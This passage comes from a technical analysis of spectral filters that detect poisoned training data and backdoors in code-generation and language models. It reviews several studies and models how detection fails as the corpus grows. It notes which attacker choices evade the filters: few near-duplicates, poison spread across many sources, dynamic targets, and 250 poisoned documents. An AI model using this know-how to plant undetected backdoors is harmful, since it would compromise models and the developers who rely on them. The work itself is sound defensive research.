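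The table gives recall for the grammatical trigger with a static target. The seq2seq model takes code as input in the form of a sequence of words, and code2seq takes paths through the code's syntax tree. Precision is recall divided by 1.5.

| Model and language | Representation | Recall, 1% poison | Recall, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, Python | Encoder output | 99.8% | 100% |
| seq2seq, Python | Context vectors | 35.7% | 99.9% |
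| seq2seq, Java | Encoder output | 3.9% | 99.9% |
| seq2seq, Java | Context vectors | 0% | 100% |
| code2seq, Java | Encoder output | 0% | 6.0% |
| code2seq, Java | Context vectors | 34.2% | 96.0% |

Sampling noise can't explain the failures at 1% poison. With 490,000 examples, even a 4,900-dimensional representation has an aspect ratio of only 0.01 and a BBP threshold of 0.1. In the two-group model, 99.9% recall at 5% poison requires a mean gap of at least 5.6σ. At 1% poison, the same gap would put the spike at three times the threshold and give about 99% recall, but recall on the Java encoder output was 3.9%. The 0% recall is also worse than chance, since random removal would have caught about 74 of the 4,900 poisoned functions. As with the image failures, ordinary variation among clean examples probably dominated the leading eigenvectors.

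High recall didn't always remove the backdoor either. In the last row of the table, the poison fraction was 5% and the filter caught 96% of the poison, leaving about 1,000 poisoned functions. After retraining, the attack still succeeded 32% of the time.

### Near-duplicates in a code-completion study

Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, tested the filter on CodeGen, a code-completion model. Their attacks made it suggest insecure code in files that contained a certain comment, such as a licence notice. They represented each file by 1,024 numbers, the average of the last hidden layer over all its words. Their main tests used only the top eigenvector, and using up to ten changed recall and precision very little.

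The intended poison rate was 2%, but when practically the whole dataset was removed, 2.5% of the removed examples were poisoned, so the poison fraction ε was about 2.5%. Discarding 2% of the data, or 0.8ε, gave a recall of 56–66% and a precision of 70–82% for nine of the ten attacks. Discarding about 3%, or 1.2ε, raised recall to about 80%, with a precision of about 67%.

In the tenth attack, numbers in a comment specified which words the model should copy from the file. Discarding 2% of the data caught 31% of the poison. To catch 80% of it, the filter had to discard 67% of the data, or about 60% when it used seven eigenvectors. Precision was then about 3%.

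The nine better results probably had little to do with the backdoors. Rubel and colleagues had made the poison by copying 40 files about 210 times each with small changes. Copies without the trigger scored about as high as copies with it, while some clean files that contained the trigger scored very low. A large set of near-copies lies close to a single point and adds variance in the direction of that point, whatever the files contain.

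They then built a version of the poison with almost no near-duplicates. Removing 2% of the data caught only 1.6% of the poison, and catching 80% of the poison required removing 86% of the data. Both results are slightly worse than removing data at random. Four of the six attacks they retested in this form still worked, with insecure code in 46–64% of completions for prompts containing the trigger. They scored only the last layer, so another layer might have done better, but a defender wouldn't know which one to choose.

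### Using more eigenvectors

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested 28 versions of the filter against nine attacks on models that summarise Python functions. They used between 1 and 50 eigenvectors, took representations from the pretrained code models CodeBERT and CodeT5, and removed 10% or 15% of the data.

At 1% poison, the attacks still succeeded 98% of the time on average when the filter used at most three eigenvectors, but only 11% of the time when it used ten or more. At 5% and 10% poison, fewer eigenvectors worked slightly better, but the differences were within the margins of error. Average attack success stayed between 76% and 92% in both groups.

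The two-group model may explain why filtering rare poison takes more eigenvectors. At a fixed mean gap, poison at 1% adds only about a fifth of the variance that it adds at 5%. More directions of ordinary variation then rank above the poison direction, so the filter must use more eigenvectors to include it. The removal budget also favoured the tests at 1% poison, where removing 10–15% of the data meant removing 10–15 times the poison fraction, compared with only 1–1.5 times at 10% poison.

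Le and colleagues report that when 5% of the data was poisoned, removing 15% of the data with the best settings left a set that was 99.67–99.83% clean. This implies a recall of 94–97% and a precision of about 32%. But they chose those settings by measuring attack success after retraining, which requires knowing the trigger.

They also tried 1% poison on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer 1.5-billion-parameter language model for code. With 50 eigenvectors, recall works out at about 96% for two of the triggers and 92% for the third. The attacks still succeeded 12.5%, 50% and 100% of the time after retraining. In the worst case, 8% of the poison remained, which would be more than 300 functions if the training set was as large as the Python set from 2020.

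Across all their tests, recall was a poor guide to attack success, with a rank correlation of 0.31 between recall and the attack's failure rate. For the share of the remaining data that was clean, the correlation was 0.76. That share is

1 − ε(1−R)/(1−b)

where R is recall and b is the fraction of the data removed. Unlike recall, it depends on how much poison is left. (At a fixed poison fraction the two measures should rank the filters almost identically, yet the paper reports very different correlations for them at 5% and 10% poison, so the exact figures need some caution.)

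The lengths of the poisoned functions that the filter missed also suggest that it was partly responding to ordinary variation among functions. With CodeBERT, the missed functions were longer on average than the caught ones at all three poison fractions, while with CodeT5 they were shorter.

### Poison without a trigger

Some attacks use no trigger. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) fine-tuned three models that turn written descriptions into Python code. The poisoned examples paired ordinary descriptions with code that had a security flaw. The training sets had about 1,200 examples, and the filter flagged about 10% of them in most runs, so flagging at random would give a recall of roughly 10%.

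The filter's recall was 21–28% with CodeT5+, 6–12% with AST-T5, and 2–10% with CodeBERT. With CodeT5+, its precision rose from 14% at 5% poison to 50% at 20%, mainly because poison was more common. With CodeBERT at 20% poison, the filter caught about 5 of 240 poisoned examples.

The choice of representation made good results unlikely. Improta used the encoder output, and the encoder reads only the description. The security flaw is in the code that the model learns to produce, so it can't appear in the representation. At best, the filter could detect that the poisoned examples had similar topics. The small training set made this harder. If the representations had 768 dimensions, like the CodeT5 output in *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025), the aspect ratio was 0.64, nearly as high as for CIFAR-10.

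Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known insecure patterns, did much better on the same data, with a recall of 58–62%. But attackers can avoid such patterns, and Semgrep recognised none of the disguised insecure code in the attacks by Rubel and colleagues.

The table compares the spectral results from the three later studies.

| Study and setting | Poison fraction | Budget | Recall | Precision |
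|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubel and colleagues, nine attacks with near-duplicates | 2.5% | 0.8ε | 56–66% | 70–82% |
| Rubel and colleagues, few duplicates | about 2.5% | 0.8ε | 1.6% | about 2% |
| Le and colleagues, best settings | 5% | 3ε | 94–97% | about 32% |
| Improta, CodeT5+ | 5–20% | 2ε to 0.5ε | 21–28% | 14–50% |
| Improta, CodeBERT | 5–20% | 2ε to 0.5ε | 2–10% | 3–7% |

### Detectors for ordinary text

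There is less evidence for ordinary text. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) applied a spectral filter to social media posts about health, which a language model used as examples in its prompt. The filter flagged 873 of 50,285 posts. A rule that flags roughly the top 2% will always flag about that many, whether or not they are poisoned, so the count does not show that the filter worked, although the paper treats it as a success.

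Other outlier detectors have also done poorly on text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three of them, along with a language model as a judge, on poisoned examples that looked like ordinary questions and answers. Most versions caught none of the poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1).

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes each example separately, without comparing it to others. It computes the example's gradient, which is the change to the model's output layer that would make the model fit that example better, and measures how evenly the gradient spreads over its leading directions. Poisoned examples tend to have more evenly spread gradients, perhaps because the model learns both the normal task and the response to the trigger from them.

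In 16 tests on Llama-2-7B with 10% poison, this method caught every poisoned example, and the attack never succeeded after retraining. On the WebQA dataset, the reported F1 scores imply a precision of 54–58%, so the filter discarded about 9% of the clean data. Zhao and colleagues did not compare it with the spectral filter.

A score computed from one example at a time has no BBP threshold, because it doesn't depend on a direction estimated from the whole dataset. But the number of clean examples it wrongly flags grows with the size of the clean data. With 250 poisoned documents among 10 million, discarding 9% of the clean ones would remove about 900,000 documents.

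### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The code studies used poison fractions of 1% or more. An attacker on a large language model needs a far smaller fraction, because the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach models to write gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. When they fine-tuned existing models, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

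If the number of poisoned documents m stays fixed while the corpus size n grows, the poison fraction is m/n and the spike strength is about

θ ≈ m‖Δ‖²/(nσ²)

The BBP threshold √(d/n) also falls as n grows, but more slowly. The eigenvector therefore carries information about the poison only if

m‖Δ‖²/σ² > √(dn)

Only the right side depends on the corpus size n, and it grows as √n. The smallest detectable mean gap is therefore proportional to n^(1/4), so it doubles when the corpus becomes 16 times as large. Larger models also usually have longer representations, which raises d and makes detection harder.

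The table gives the smallest detectable gap for 250 poisoned examples in 4,096 dimensions. The last two rows correspond to the training data for the 600-million- and 13-billion-parameter models, assuming 1,000 tokens (word pieces) per document.

| Clean examples | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.4σ |
| 5,000 (the CIFAR-10 case) | 4.4σ |
| 100,000 | 9.0σ |
| 12 million | 30σ |
| 260 million | 64σ |

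These figures are for the two-group model and assume the same representation size throughout. Larger models might respond more strongly to a trigger, but the gap would have to more than double between the last two rows for the poison to remain detectable.

With 12 million documents, the top eigenvector is no longer even the best simple score in this model. Ranking documents by their plain distance from the average would catch 90% of the poison at a gap of about 23σ, while PCA would still get no signal. PCA's advantage comes from combining the evidence from many poisoned examples, and 250 are too few in such a large corpus. (Real documents differ much more in their distance from the average than the model assumes, so a distance filter would probably remove mostly unusual clean text.)

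### Inspecting a slice of the corpus

A defender can improve the odds by scoring a smaller part of the corpus that still contains much of the poison. Suppose that a slice holds a fraction f of the documents and a fraction a of the poison. The ratio of spike strength to threshold then changes by a factor of

a/√f

A slice with 1% of the corpus therefore makes detection easier if it contains more than 10% of the poison. A random slice makes detection harder, because it removes poison and clean documents in the same proportion. Sorting CIFAR-10 by label puts all the poison in about a tenth of the data, which raises the ratio by a factor of about 3.2.

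In one example, a corpus of 10 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the data have 4,096 dimensions, and the mean gap is 8σ. The filter always removes 375 documents, and each slice in the table contains all 250 poisoned documents.

| Documents scored | Poison fraction | Spike strength θ | BBP threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0025% | 0.0016 | 0.020 | 0.004% | 0.003% |
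| 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.4% | 0.25% |
| 50,000 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 0.29 | 61% | 40% |
| 25,000 | 1% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 99.6% | 66% |

When the filter scores the whole corpus, it will almost certainly remove no poisoned documents. In the slice of 25,000, it removes 249 of the 250 poisoned documents. The limit on slice size is about 62,000 documents, or about 9,000 with the smaller gap of 5σ from the running case.

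Without knowing which slice contains the poison, the defender could divide the corpus into 400 slices of 25,000 documents and remove 375 from each. This would discard 150,000 documents, or 1.5% of the corpus, to catch 249 poisoned ones. Precision would be only 0.17%, but a developer with 10 million documents may be able to tolerate the loss.

All of this depends on the poison being concentrated in one slice. Grouping documents by website or contributor would work against an attacker who used a single source, but not against one who spread 250 documents over hundreds of sites. Grouping by output would isolate attacks that always teach the same response, such as Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's static-target attacks, but not their dynamic-target attacks.

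A detector with many false alarms could also select the slice. If the method from Zhao and colleagues still caught all the poison and flagged 9% of the clean documents, the ratio of spike strength to threshold would be about 3.3 times as high in the flagged slice as in the whole corpus. That isn't enough in the example, where the ratio for the whole corpus is 0.08. For the spike to exceed the threshold, a slice containing all the poison would have to be smaller than about 0.6% of the corpus.
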